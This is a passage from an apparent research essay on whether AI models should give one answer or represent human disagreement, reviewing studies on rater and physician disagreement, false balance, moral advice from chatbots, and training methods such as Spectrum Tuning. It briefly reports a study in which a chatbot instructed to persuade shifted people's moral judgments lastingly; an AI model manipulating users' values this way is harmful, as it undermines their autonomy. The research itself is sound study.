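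The information doesn't have to be reliable. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a gambler can listen to a doubtful racing tip before betting and expect to do no worse, if the gambler estimates how doubtful it is and allows for that. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved a version of the theorem for people who learn something without becoming certain of it. But these results don't cover a reader who treats a rough "90 in 100" as exact, and Reynolds (2020), in *Having too much information can lead us to make worse decisions*, reports research suggesting that extra information can make people's choices worse.

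The theorem also requires that learning something doesn't change the value of the acts. Skyrms cites an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone who would enjoy a crime novel less after learning who the villain is. A best man who knows that 30 people will hate his joke may tell it badly. This problem probably matters less often than the effort of reading or the harm from misreading, because most advice doesn't spoil the thing it's about.

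A less obvious assumption is that people can tell exactly what they have learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine glancing at an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions. If the hand is at 53, the glance only narrows it down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the glance favours "even" when the truth is "odd", and the reverse happens when the hand is at an even number. Anyone betting on odd or even would do better not to look. Philosophers dispute whether perception works this way, and a written figure such as "70 in 100" avoids the problem.

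### When the user wants one word

A model that estimates how people are split and then picks the best action can give the same advice every time, which answers the objection about sampling. However, it gives up distributional pluralism when it advises.

If a user will accept only a one-word answer, the model can still use the split to choose the word, but the answer shows no disagreement and so lacks Overton pluralism. The user also can't check the payoffs the model assumed. If the model assumes that offending a guest is 5 times as bad as amusing one is good, but the best man would have said 2, then "cut" is the wrong advice for him when 70% of guests would be amused and 30% offended, and he has no way to notice.

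## The case that it depends on the question and the user

How much the split among the wedding guests matters depends on why they disagree. If the 30 guests who object to the joke have misread a word, the best man can fix the wording and stop worrying about them. If they think it's cruel to bring up the groom's divorce, he has to decide how much that matters. How much time he has also makes a difference. With weeks to go, he can consider both reactions, but if he is already holding the microphone, he needs to be told whether to cut the joke or keep it.

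On the third view, representing disagreement makes some answers less useful and others more useful, so neither "always commit" nor "always show both sides" is a good rule.

### Why people disagree

Researchers who collect human judgments to train models often start by separating noise from signal. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as disagreement from inattention, unclear instructions or mistakes, and signal as disagreement that arises because people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the material, the design of the task, or the people doing the judging, and notes that these can interact. For example, different groups may interpret an ambiguous sentence differently.

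An adviser needs slightly different categories, because the aim is to work out whether the user is owed a single answer.

Some people disagree only because they fill in missing context differently. When a best man asks whether a joke suits his speech, one guest might imagine it told at dinner with children at the table, and another at midnight by the bar. The model should ask when the speech is, or state what it has assumed, before giving a single answer. With that settled, the guests may well agree.

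Sometimes people disagree because one of them has made an error. If 30 guests think the joke is about the bride's late father when it's about the groom's dog, they are wrong, and a model should give one answer about what the joke means. The error still matters for predicting how guests will react, since those who misunderstand the joke will be just as upset as if it were about the father.

On questions of taste, nobody is mistaken. If the best man asks which of two fonts to use on the place cards, the model should give him a single answer, based on his taste or the couple's. Which font other people prefer is mostly irrelevant.

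People can disagree about values even when they have all the facts. Two guests may both know what the joke says and still disagree about whether a divorce is a fair target. If the best man asks what to do, the model should give him a recommendation, because he has to do something, but it will rest on a judgment about the objectors' feelings that he may not share. If he asks whether such jokes are wrong in general, he doesn't have to choose, and a single answer would present an unresolved moral dispute as settled.

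A single split in opinion can have several causes. Ten of the 30 objectors might have misheard, ten might hate puns, and ten might object on principle.

### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of model answers. They set aside pairs where everyone had only slight preferences or none. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, they disagreed in 24%. The researchers then read samples of the pairs with disagreement and sorted the causes into ten categories.

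| Class | What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
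| Refusals | Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair could have several causes. The sorting involved some judgment. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new examples from each collection, their agreement was 0.59 for one and 0.58 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

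Most disagreements in the table are about taste. Disagreements about values appear mainly under refusals, such as whether a model should list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. But the raters were comparing finished answers, so these shares don't show how often people disagree about the questions themselves. For example, Zhang and colleagues classify one pair of answers as a disagreement about length. The prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words on factors to consider, and the other was 53 words saying that it depends on the person's taste.

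The most common disagreement in these collections is over whether an answer should be long or short. A single answer can't be both, so the model has to find out which the user prefers. This requires the ability to adapt to a particular person, and Overton pluralism doesn't help.

### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench tests how well models answer health questions. Physicians read a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, then mark whether the response meets the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

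Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in their marks, and differences between the 34 criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was tied to the particular case. The choice of criterion explained less of the variance in disagreement, between 3.6% and 6.9%. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and removing the marks of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

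Missing information had the clearest effect. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately agreed on what kind of uncertainty the prompt contained. The markers disagreed 28.0% of the time where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity and 13.2% where there was none.

The physicians were judging responses, not choosing treatments, so this doesn't mean that doctors agree about unsettled medical questions. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently could still agree that a response had explained the options well.

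The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. The quality of the response explained a similar amount, because physicians agreed about clearly good or bad responses but disagreed about borderline ones. Borgohain and Mariathas put the unexplained share at about 97%.

A factor that explains little variance can still have a sizeable practical effect. Physicians disagreed on roughly 1,640 of the 8,526 cases. If supplying the missing details had lowered the disagreement rate in cases that lacked them from 28.0% to 13.2%, about 500 of those disagreements, or 31%, would have gone away. This estimate assumes that the missing details caused the extra disagreement, which the comparison can't prove.

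Some of the unexplained disagreement may not reflect different views. No physician marked the same case twice, so the data don't measure how often physicians would disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of borderline breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Also, 94.1% of the cases were marked by just two physicians each. Even if 95% of all physicians would give a response the same mark, two physicians chosen at random would disagree about it 9.5% of the time.

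The study is good support for treating missing context as a problem to fix before answering. It is less encouraging for any plan that requires a model to identify the cause of each disagreement, since two researchers who could see all the marks mostly couldn't identify it themselves.

### False balance

When nearly everyone agrees, a model that gives each side a paragraph risks false balance. To avoid this, Sorensen and colleagues suggest reporting how much support each view has. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether that is enough.

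In the first set of experiments, US adults estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films on a scale from 0 to 100. Critics had mostly liked five of the films and were lukewarm or divided about the other five. Everyone saw a table of how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. One group also read two excerpts, one from the most positive review and one from the most negative, with labels explaining how Koehler had picked them.

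People who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good and mediocre films. The effect was largest when they had to rate each excerpt first. In that case, their estimates for the good films averaged 84.0, compared with 88.9 among people who saw only the table. The two groups' estimates for the mediocre films were almost the same (53.5 and 53.8).

The second experiment used the views of a real panel of economists and analysed answers from 393 people. On whether a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel economy rules for cars, 93% of the economists agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages, and others also saw one comment from each side. On this question and another with 86% agreement, the comments made the economists seem less united and made participants less likely to think there was enough agreement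 to guide government policy. Showing the percentages before the comments instead of after them didn't prevent this. On two questions that divided the economists, the comments made little difference.

The distortion was not statistically significant when Koehler used the most literal measure, asking participants how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement. Perhaps people can understand a figure like 93% and still feel that the matter is contested.

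Koehler reports that about 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet. None of the economics questions was quite that lopsided, but if the pattern holds, a model that writes "97 in 100 experts agree" and then quotes one expert from each camp will understate the consensus. The model would do better to give the figure and the majority's reasons, and to mention the dissent in a clause unless the user asks for more. Koehler suggests testing whether it helps to quote experts in proportion to their numbers, but at 97 to 3 that would take about 32 majority comments for every dissenting one. Emphasising the expert consensus is a more practical remedy, and Northwestern's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* says that readers gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that did so.

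A 97/3 split among the wedding guests should be treated differently from one among climate scientists. The dissent of three scientists is weak evidence that the other 97 are wrong about the climate, but three guests who would be hurt by the joke would be just as hurt if everyone else laughed. By the earlier scoring, the best man should still tell the joke unless offending a guest is more than 32 times as bad as amusing one is good, which it might be if the three are the bride and her parents.

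Leaving out a minority view can be a mistake on factual questions too. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) audited systems in which several AI agents discuss a medical case and settle on an answer. In 5.11% of cases, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view. The disagreement was between AI agents, not doctors, but a model that reports only the majority's answer to a medical question could fail in the same way.

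### Patients who want a recommendation

Doctors have long had to decide whether to recommend a treatment or set out the options. Levinson, Kao and colleagues (2005), in *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making*, surveyed 2,765 US adults. Of these, 96% wanted their doctor to offer choices and ask their opinion, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. At least 48% therefore wanted both, so people who want to hear the options don't necessarily want to make the final decision themselves.

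For *Are Physicians' Recommendations to Limit Life Support Beneficial or Burdensome?* (2009), White, Evans and colleagues showed two videos to 169 people who were making decisions for critically ill patients. Both videos showed a doctor discussing whether to limit life support, and they differed only in whether the doctor made a recommendation. Of the viewers, 56% preferred the version with a recommendation, 42% preferred the version without one, and 2% found both equally acceptable. A doctor who always made a recommendation, or never did, would go against the wishes of many families.

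Those figures are about preferences, and people may not benefit from the advice they want. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue reported following the advice. Participants were no less likely to follow higher-stakes advice, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% acted on it. But the well-being of people who had discussed personal issues improved no more than the control group's.

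The trial shows that many users act on a model's advice, which increases the harm from a confident answer that is wrong for the person who asked. But it didn't compare recommendations with balanced answers, so it can't show which would have served people better.

### Moral advice

On moral questions, a model that commits to one answer may determine the user's opinion. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) provided early evidence in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it.

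They then showed each of 1,851 US residents one of these answers and one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the second, somebody can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. The advice shifted people's judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it changed which answer the majority gave. The effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". Yet 80% of participants thought they would have made the same judgment without it. The analysis covered only the 767 people who could correctly identify both the advice and its source, so the results may not apply to less attentive readers.

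The same researchers ran a follow-up in May 2023 with 1,269 people to test whether ChatGPT's arguments were what persuaded them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) reported in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* that when the advice came with an argument, 70% approved of the sacrifice if the advice favoured it, compared with 27% if the advice opposed it. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The researchers suspect that advice gives people an easy way to escape a dilemma. They also note that ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on the trolley problem, so the experiments show how people responded to early versions.

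Later studies have mostly found the same influence in other settings. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. Some decisions didn't change, especially those based on negative emotions. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examines everyday choices between selfish and generous acts. People were as open to a model's advice after it had done badly on earlier questions as after it had done well. Again, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

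The effects may also last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with a neutral one. Only the chatbot instructed to persuade shifted their judgments, and the shift was larger two weeks later. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain.

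In 2023, Krügel and colleagues concluded that chatbots should decline to take a moral stance, and ideally give arguments on both sides. That seems sensible for the trolley problem, where nobody has to act on the answer. It is less convincing for the best man, who has to decide whether to tell the joke and has asked for help.

People may also care less about having a model endorse their choice than these studies suggest. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and then showed them three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option but gave reasons based on a competing value. The third gave reasons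 based on the person's values but recommended the opposite option. Participants chose the third adviser 40% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from an even split.

The preference is modest. Because all three advisers gave committed answers, the study can't show whether people would have preferred a balanced one. But it suggests that a recommendation can be useful even when the user leans the other way, as long as it addresses what they care about.

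### Urgent and delegated tasks

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as sending messages or making bookings, as well as writing text. Suppose the best man tells an agent to send his speech to the printer by five o'clock. The agent has to either include the joke or leave it out, since a list of the guests' opinions would be no use to the printer. Waiting is also a choice with consequences, because the speech won't be printed if the agent does nothing.

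Some actions can match a split. If 70 guests want beef and 30 want the vegetarian meal, the agent can order 70 of one and 30 of the other, so everybody gets what they asked for. The joke can't be divided, so the agent needs a way to turn the split into one action. As with advice, how much harm each mistake would do matters more than which side is larger. When the agent is unsure, it can also favour the choice that is easier to undo. If it sends the version without the joke and tells the best man what it left out and why, he can still add the line on the night.

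Urgent questions are similar, even when the model only gives advice. Somebody with crushing chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance. Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of the HealthBench cases about emergency referrals, the second-highest rate of seven groups, but a person in that position can't use that disagreement. A single answer is justified because a missed heart attack could kill them, while an unnecessary trip to hospital might take up an evening.

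Users seem warier of agents than of advisers. When Park and colleagues asked participants which of the three advisers they would use for new tasks, they chose none of them 12% of the time for consultation and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. In the second case, preferences also shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only the participant's reasons to the one that shared their decision as well. The tasks were hypothetical, but the shift makes sense because users can ignore a recommendation they disagree with, while an agent may carry it out before they notice.

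### When the model can't tell which case it is in

One objection is that a model often lacks information about why people disagree or what the user needs. In those cases, "it depends" is true but gives no guidance on how to answer, so the model still needs a default.

Some evidence supports the objection. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would divide physicians, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on simple features such as length and wording scored 0.58, and those based on numerical representations of the text's meaning scored 0.485. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 at picking out the pairs of answers that strongly divided raters. Models they trained to predict a range of ratings instead of a single score reached 0.65 at best.

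Neither study asked a leading model to explain why people might disagree, so both probably understate what current assistants can do. Noticing that the best man hasn't said when he will give his speech is much easier than predicting whether two particular physicians will disagree. Moral questions may be harder to spot. Krügel and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that developers could easily train ChatGPT to recognise the trolley problem, but that everyday dilemmas are varied and subtle. An inexperienced user won't notice if the model misses one.

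The main reply is that the model can ask users whether they want a recommendation. A doctor can find this out from a family with one short question, and a chatbot can do the same. The model only needs to ask when the user's answer could change its advice enough to be worth the interruption.

Suppose 85 guests would find the joke fine and 15 would take offence. The model thinks it equally likely that the best man sees offending a guest as 2 times or 10 times as bad as amusing one is good. The value of telling the joke, per guest, is then:

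- 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 if the ratio is 2
- 0.85 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65 if the ratio is 10

Keeping the joke scores −0.05 per guest on average, so a model that doesn't ask should say "cut it", which scores 0. If it asks, it can say "keep it" in the first case and "cut it" in the second, which averages 0.275 per guest, or 27.5 points over the whole wedding. With a 95/5 split, he should tell the joke at either ratio, so asking would waste his time.

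Clarifying questions work best when the model lacks context or the answer depends on the user's own tastes and priorities. They help less with error, since a user who has a fact wrong will repeat it confidently, and they can't settle a dispute about values among other people. The best man may not know why his guests object either. Too many questions would also revive the complaint that the model hands the work back to the user. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge scored clarifying questions below answers that covered several readings of the prompt, which may give developers a reason to discourage questions.

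In an emergency there may be no time to ask the user questions, and an agent may be working while the user is asleep. The agent can ask some questions before it starts, but others will only come up during the job.

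## Whether training on the spread of human judgment costs capability

If representing disagreement conflicts with usefulness, training a model to match the spread of human judgment should make it worse at something else, such as answering factual questions, following instructions or writing answers that people like. Otherwise, the training should do little harm. The evidence so far leans towards little harm, but the most informative experiment did not include the one measurement that would test this directly.

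### What instruction tuning does to the spread

Ordinary instruction tuning improves some abilities and damages others. In their work on Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three openly downloadable models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. In a typical task, the model read a description and some of one person's answers, then predicted that person's next answer. For example, a good model could use someone's reactions to nine jokes to adjust its guess about their reaction to a tenth.

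On tasks like these, where answers vary from person to person or from one random draw to the next, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 gains involved predicting which chatbot answer somebody would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning trains models to do. The researchers tried three prompt formats on each instruction-tuned model and counted its best result, so unfamiliar formatting probably doesn't explain the drop.

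On eight standard tests with right answers, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so the tuned models could still use examples in a prompt. They did worse when the examples called for something other than their usual answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that instruction tuning gives models expectations too strong for a few examples to override, perhaps because so many of the training tasks have a single right answer.

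The instruction-tuned models were also worse at matching whole populations. The researchers measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model's answer probabilities and the true distribution on seven datasets, including personality questionnaires, film ratings and international opinion surveys. The divergence averaged 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning increased the divergence in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on an artificial task about random draws from an urn, where the divergence fell from 0.124 to 0.086.

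Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpret the loss of variety more favourably. They argue that this kind of training mostly removes irrelevant and unhelpful content, and that the model then combines information in one longer answer that a pretrained model would spread over several. Suppose a pretrained model answers the best man's question ten times. One answer might mention the groom's divorce, another the bride's parents, and a third might contain irrelevant details about wedding etiquette. An assistant might mention both the divorce and the parents every time. Its ten answers would be more alike, but the best man would learn more from it because he asks only once.

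On this account, instruction tuning replaces distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism, and users lose little. That is plausible for open questions with long answers, but it can't explain the survey results, because each survey answer is a single option. The best man also can't learn from a longer answer how many guests hold each view unless the model can estimate the numbers.

### Training on answers that a program can check

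Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. The resulting reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models are better at predicting how people's judgments split. They used social media posts that several people had judged for hate speech or emotion, and pairs of chatbot answers that several people had compared. Each prompt included the guidelines for the human judges and told the model to consider why they might disagree.

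The study compared reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 family with ordinary assistants built on the same pretrained models, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). The reasoning models came closer to the human split than the ordinary assistants in only 18% of comparisons on items where between a third and a half of the judges were in the minority. They came closer in 62% on randomly chosen items, many of which had little disagreement. A model that usually predicts near-unanimity would produce both results, because its predictions would be accurate only when most people agree.

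The reasoning models didn't make up for this by predicting the majority's label better, since they were more accurate in only 36% of those comparisons. Training on checkable answers may have improved their maths, but it didn't help on these tasks.

The problem seems to come from the reasoning models' training rather than from writing out the reasoning. In 70% of comparisons, ordinary assistants came closer to the human split on the divided items when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. Making the reasoning models think for longer had no significant effect on those items. The comparison isn't clean, though, because most of the R1 models in the study had learned by imitating the largest one instead of practising on checkable problems themselves. Newer reasoning models may also behave differently.

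Both studies examine how ordinary training affects a model's grasp of disagreement. Even if a model loses that grasp as it becomes more capable, teaching it the spread of human judgment might not make it less capable. Finding out would require training a model on that spread and testing its other abilities.

### How Spectrum Tuning works

Sorensen and colleagues did this with a method called Spectrum Tuning. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many record how individuals answered opinion surveys, rated films, or judged whether a remark was sarcastic or hateful. Others are lists of interchangeable things, such as haiku and baby names, or draws from known random processes, such as flips of a biased coin. The training then works as follows:

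1. The researchers write each task as a description followed by a series of answers. For the wedding, the description might be "guests say whether they find this joke fine or offensive", followed by individual guests' answers. If each answer responds to a different question, the question comes just before it.
2. They shuffle the answers, so that their order carries no information.
3. The model predicts each answer from the description and the answers before it.
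4. The researchers score only these predictions. The model gets no credit for predicting the wording of the description or the questions.
5. They adjust the model to improve its scores, and go through the data once.

When the model predicts the first guest's answer, it has only the description, so the best it can do is match the split among guests in general. With later guests, it learns to revise that estimate based on the answers so far, for example if eight of the first nine were "offensive". In a fifth of the sequences the researchers leave out the description, so the model has to work out the task from the answers alone.

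The scoring rule is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that actually came next. Suppose 70% of guests say "fine" and the model puts probability q on "fine". Its average loss is:

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.693 when q is 0.5, 0.611 when q is 0.7, and 1.389 when q is 0.99. It is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. A model that puts 99% on "fine" does slightly better on the 70 guests who agree and far worse on the 30 who don't. This loss therefore rewards matching the share of guests who say "fine", unlike the earlier calculation about agreeing with a random guest, which rewarded always saying "fine".

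Training on the data only once matters because the calculation assumes that the model hasn't already seen the answer it is predicting. After several passes, the model could memorise that the third guest in a particular sequence said "offensive" and put nearly all its probability on that answer. Its loss on the training data would fall, but it would be overconfident about new guests. A single pass leaves little opportunity for memorisation, although it doesn't guarantee a calibrated model. Across five test datasets and three models, the Spectrum-tuned version had the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons with the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

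When the researchers scored only the last answer in each sequence, average divergence rose from the full method's 0.069 to 0.103, probably because the model never had to estimate a split from the description alone. They also trained models in the same format on a small set of questions with right answers. Those models had a divergence of 0.111, worse than the pretrained models' 0.083. The same amount of data from tasks with varied answers gave 0.086. This suggests practice on single-answer questions can itself narrow a model's answers, whatever the format.

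### What the models gained

The full method had an average divergence of 0.069, much better than the instruction-tuned models' 0.228 and somewhat better than the pretrained models' 0.083. Compared with the pretrained versions, Spectrum Tuning improved the match in 10 of 21 cases, made no significant difference in 10 and worsened it in 1. All the test datasets came from sources not in the training data.

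Divergence doesn't measure how often pretrained models give invalid answers, because the researchers discarded everything except the permitted options and rescaled the remaining probabilities before calculating it. If people split 70/30 between "fine" and "offensive", a model that put 35% on "fine", 15% on "offensive" and the other half on irrelevant text would get a perfect score. The pretrained models put only about half their probability on valid answers. Spectrum Tuning raised this to over 90%, almost as high as in the instruction-tuned models, which makes the models more usable for simulating surveys.

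A third measure, yield, is the number of different valid answers a model produces in 100 attempts. The researchers measured it on 22 tasks with many valid answers, which a program can check. With only a description of the task, the average yield was 5.8 for pretrained models, 11.7 for instruction-tuned ones and 36.7 for Spectrum-tuned ones. The pretrained models mostly gave invalid answers, while the instruction-tuned models gave valid but repetitive ones. When the prompt also included three examples, the averages rose to 44.2, 20.7 and 49.2, respectively.

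A high yield would help a best man who wants 30 ideas for replacing the joke. It matters less if he wants one good idea, and there the instruction-tuned models had a slight advantage. Without examples, they gave valid answers more than 70% of the time, compared with more than 60% for Spectrum-tuned models.

### Where the loss in capability comes from

The appendix to the Spectrum Tuning paper reports six standard benchmarks. These are the averages over the three models, as percentages.

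| Benchmark | What it tests | Pretrained | Spectrum-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | How often an AI judge prefers the model's chat answers to a reference model's | 14.7 | 13.3 | 47.2 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 48.6 | 49.9 | 82.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 45.4 | 46.7 | 58.6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 28.1 | 28.1 | 36.8 |
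| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning problems | 71.6 | 72.2 | 77.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 48.6 | 48.3 | 57.1 |

A comparison of the last two columns shows that the Spectrum-tuned models were far worse at chat and at following instructions, and moderately worse at questions with right answers. But they were about as good as the pretrained models they started from. Of the 18 scores, 9 were higher than the pretrained model's and 9 were lower. Some changes were sizeable in both directions. For example, Qwen fell from 38.6% to 33.9% on GPQA, while Llama rose from 29.6% to 37.7% on IFEval.

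The gap doesn't show that learning the spread of human judgment damaged the models. The Spectrum-tuned models had never been trained to be assistants, so they would be expected to do badly at chat anyway. Part of the gap may also come from testing, because the researchers used different settings and task descriptions for pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

A fairer test would start from an assistant. Sorensen and colleagues also applied Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned versions. Average divergence was 0.069, the same as for the pretrained versions. When the prompt contained only a description, yield was slightly lower, at 33.4 instead of 36.7. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't stop a model from learning the spread afterwards. But the table of benchmark scores leaves these models out, so we can't tell from it whether they were still good assistants.

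If their scores had stayed near the instruction-tuned level, that would have been strong evidence against a conflict. A fall to the pretrained level would have been harder to interpret, because models often lose skills that their latest training data doesn't exercise, and Spectrum Tuning contains no ordinary practice as an assistant. The next step would be to mix assistant data with Spectrum Tuning's data and see whether one model could learn both jobs. Until somebody reports such a test for these models, the suggestion that developers may need separate models for the two jobs is a guess.

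The researchers also had people judge Gemma's answers to 200 open-ended chat prompts. On one set of 100, the Spectrum-tuned model produced more distinct, usable answers than either the pretrained or the instruction-tuned version. On the other set, it did about as well as the pretrained version and often ignored requirements such as "In five words". The Spectrum-tuned models also try to follow any description they receive, including harmful ones, because the method doesn't train them to refuse.

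All these models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers note that nobody has yet checked whether the results hold for larger ones.

### Keeping every rater's score

A simpler way to use disagreement is to keep it in the training data but still train the model to give a single answer. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, trained image classifiers on "soft labels", which record the share of people who chose each category instead of a single correct one. If most people saw a cat in a blurry picture and some saw a dog, the classifier learned both shares. Classifiers trained this way did better on new sets of images and were harder to fool with deliberately altered ones. The result may not carry over to judgments such as whether a joke is too risky, which don't have a right answer in the way a blurry picture does.

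Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested something similar with language models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. A model without safety training had written the responses, so some were extremely offensive. About three people rated each response, stating on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that it was toxic. They also rated four other qualities, including helpfulness. On average across the five qualities, raters gave the same response different scores 85% of the time.

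The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven models on each version. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes better-rated responses more likely and worse-rated ones less likely without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

| How the training data handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
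|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Use the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's score | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that including more perspectives made the models safer.

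The results support the narrower conclusion that most of the benefit doesn't depend on preserving disagreement. Averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping every one, even though an average hides disagreement. If one rater gives a response 1 and another gives it 5, the average is 3, the same as if both had given it 3.

Majority voting may have done badly because it is unreliable with so few raters. Three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different scores, and the researchers then broke the tie at random. This would make majority voting similar to picking one rater, and the two methods did have similar results. With 100 raters for each response, majority voting might have done much better.

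The datasets also differed in size. The 1,761 responses received 5,475 toxicity ratings, so keeping every rating supplied about three times as many scores as averaging or voting. If raters disagreed about toxicity roughly 85% of the time, only about 260 responses would have had unanimous ratings. The extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) confirms that the consensus method left fewer examples, but doesn't give the final number of training pairs for each method. The weak result for consensus could be due to a lack of data. The fairest comparison is between averaging and majority voting, since both began with one score for each response.

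This experiment measured only toxicity, so it can't show whether the models became more or less helpful. A model can become less toxic by saying less. The extended version also tests general knowledge, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Mean accuracy across the seven models rose by 0.1 percentage points after training on every rating. It fell by 0.3 points after averaging the ratings, 0.6 after using one rater's score, 1.0 after majority voting and 1.1 after consensus. These differences are small for a test of this length, and two of the models started at or below the 25% expected from guessing. Still, the results give no sign that keeping the disagreement in the data made the models less knowledgeable.

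The trained models also didn't represent disagreement in their answers. The researchers set them to give the same answer every time they received the same prompt, and the training encouraged less toxic responses, not responses that covered several views. In the wedding example, this is like using all 100 guests' reactions to train a model to write better jokes. The guests' disagreement might improve the jokes, but the best man wouldn't learn from them that the guests had disagreed.

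### Rewarding answers for covering several views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models to put several views in one answer and then measured the answers' quality. Their method, OP-GRPO, uses about 31,000 situations, each with at least five distinct perspectives. The models first imitate 16,000 sample answers, which list the perspectives and then summarise them in ordinary prose. A model then writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring system assigns each one a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

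The reward has three parts:

- **Coverage**, worth up to 1.5 points, depends on the share of the reference perspectives that appear in the answer.
- **Uniqueness**, worth up to 0.3 points, depends on the share of the answer's perspectives that are different from one another.
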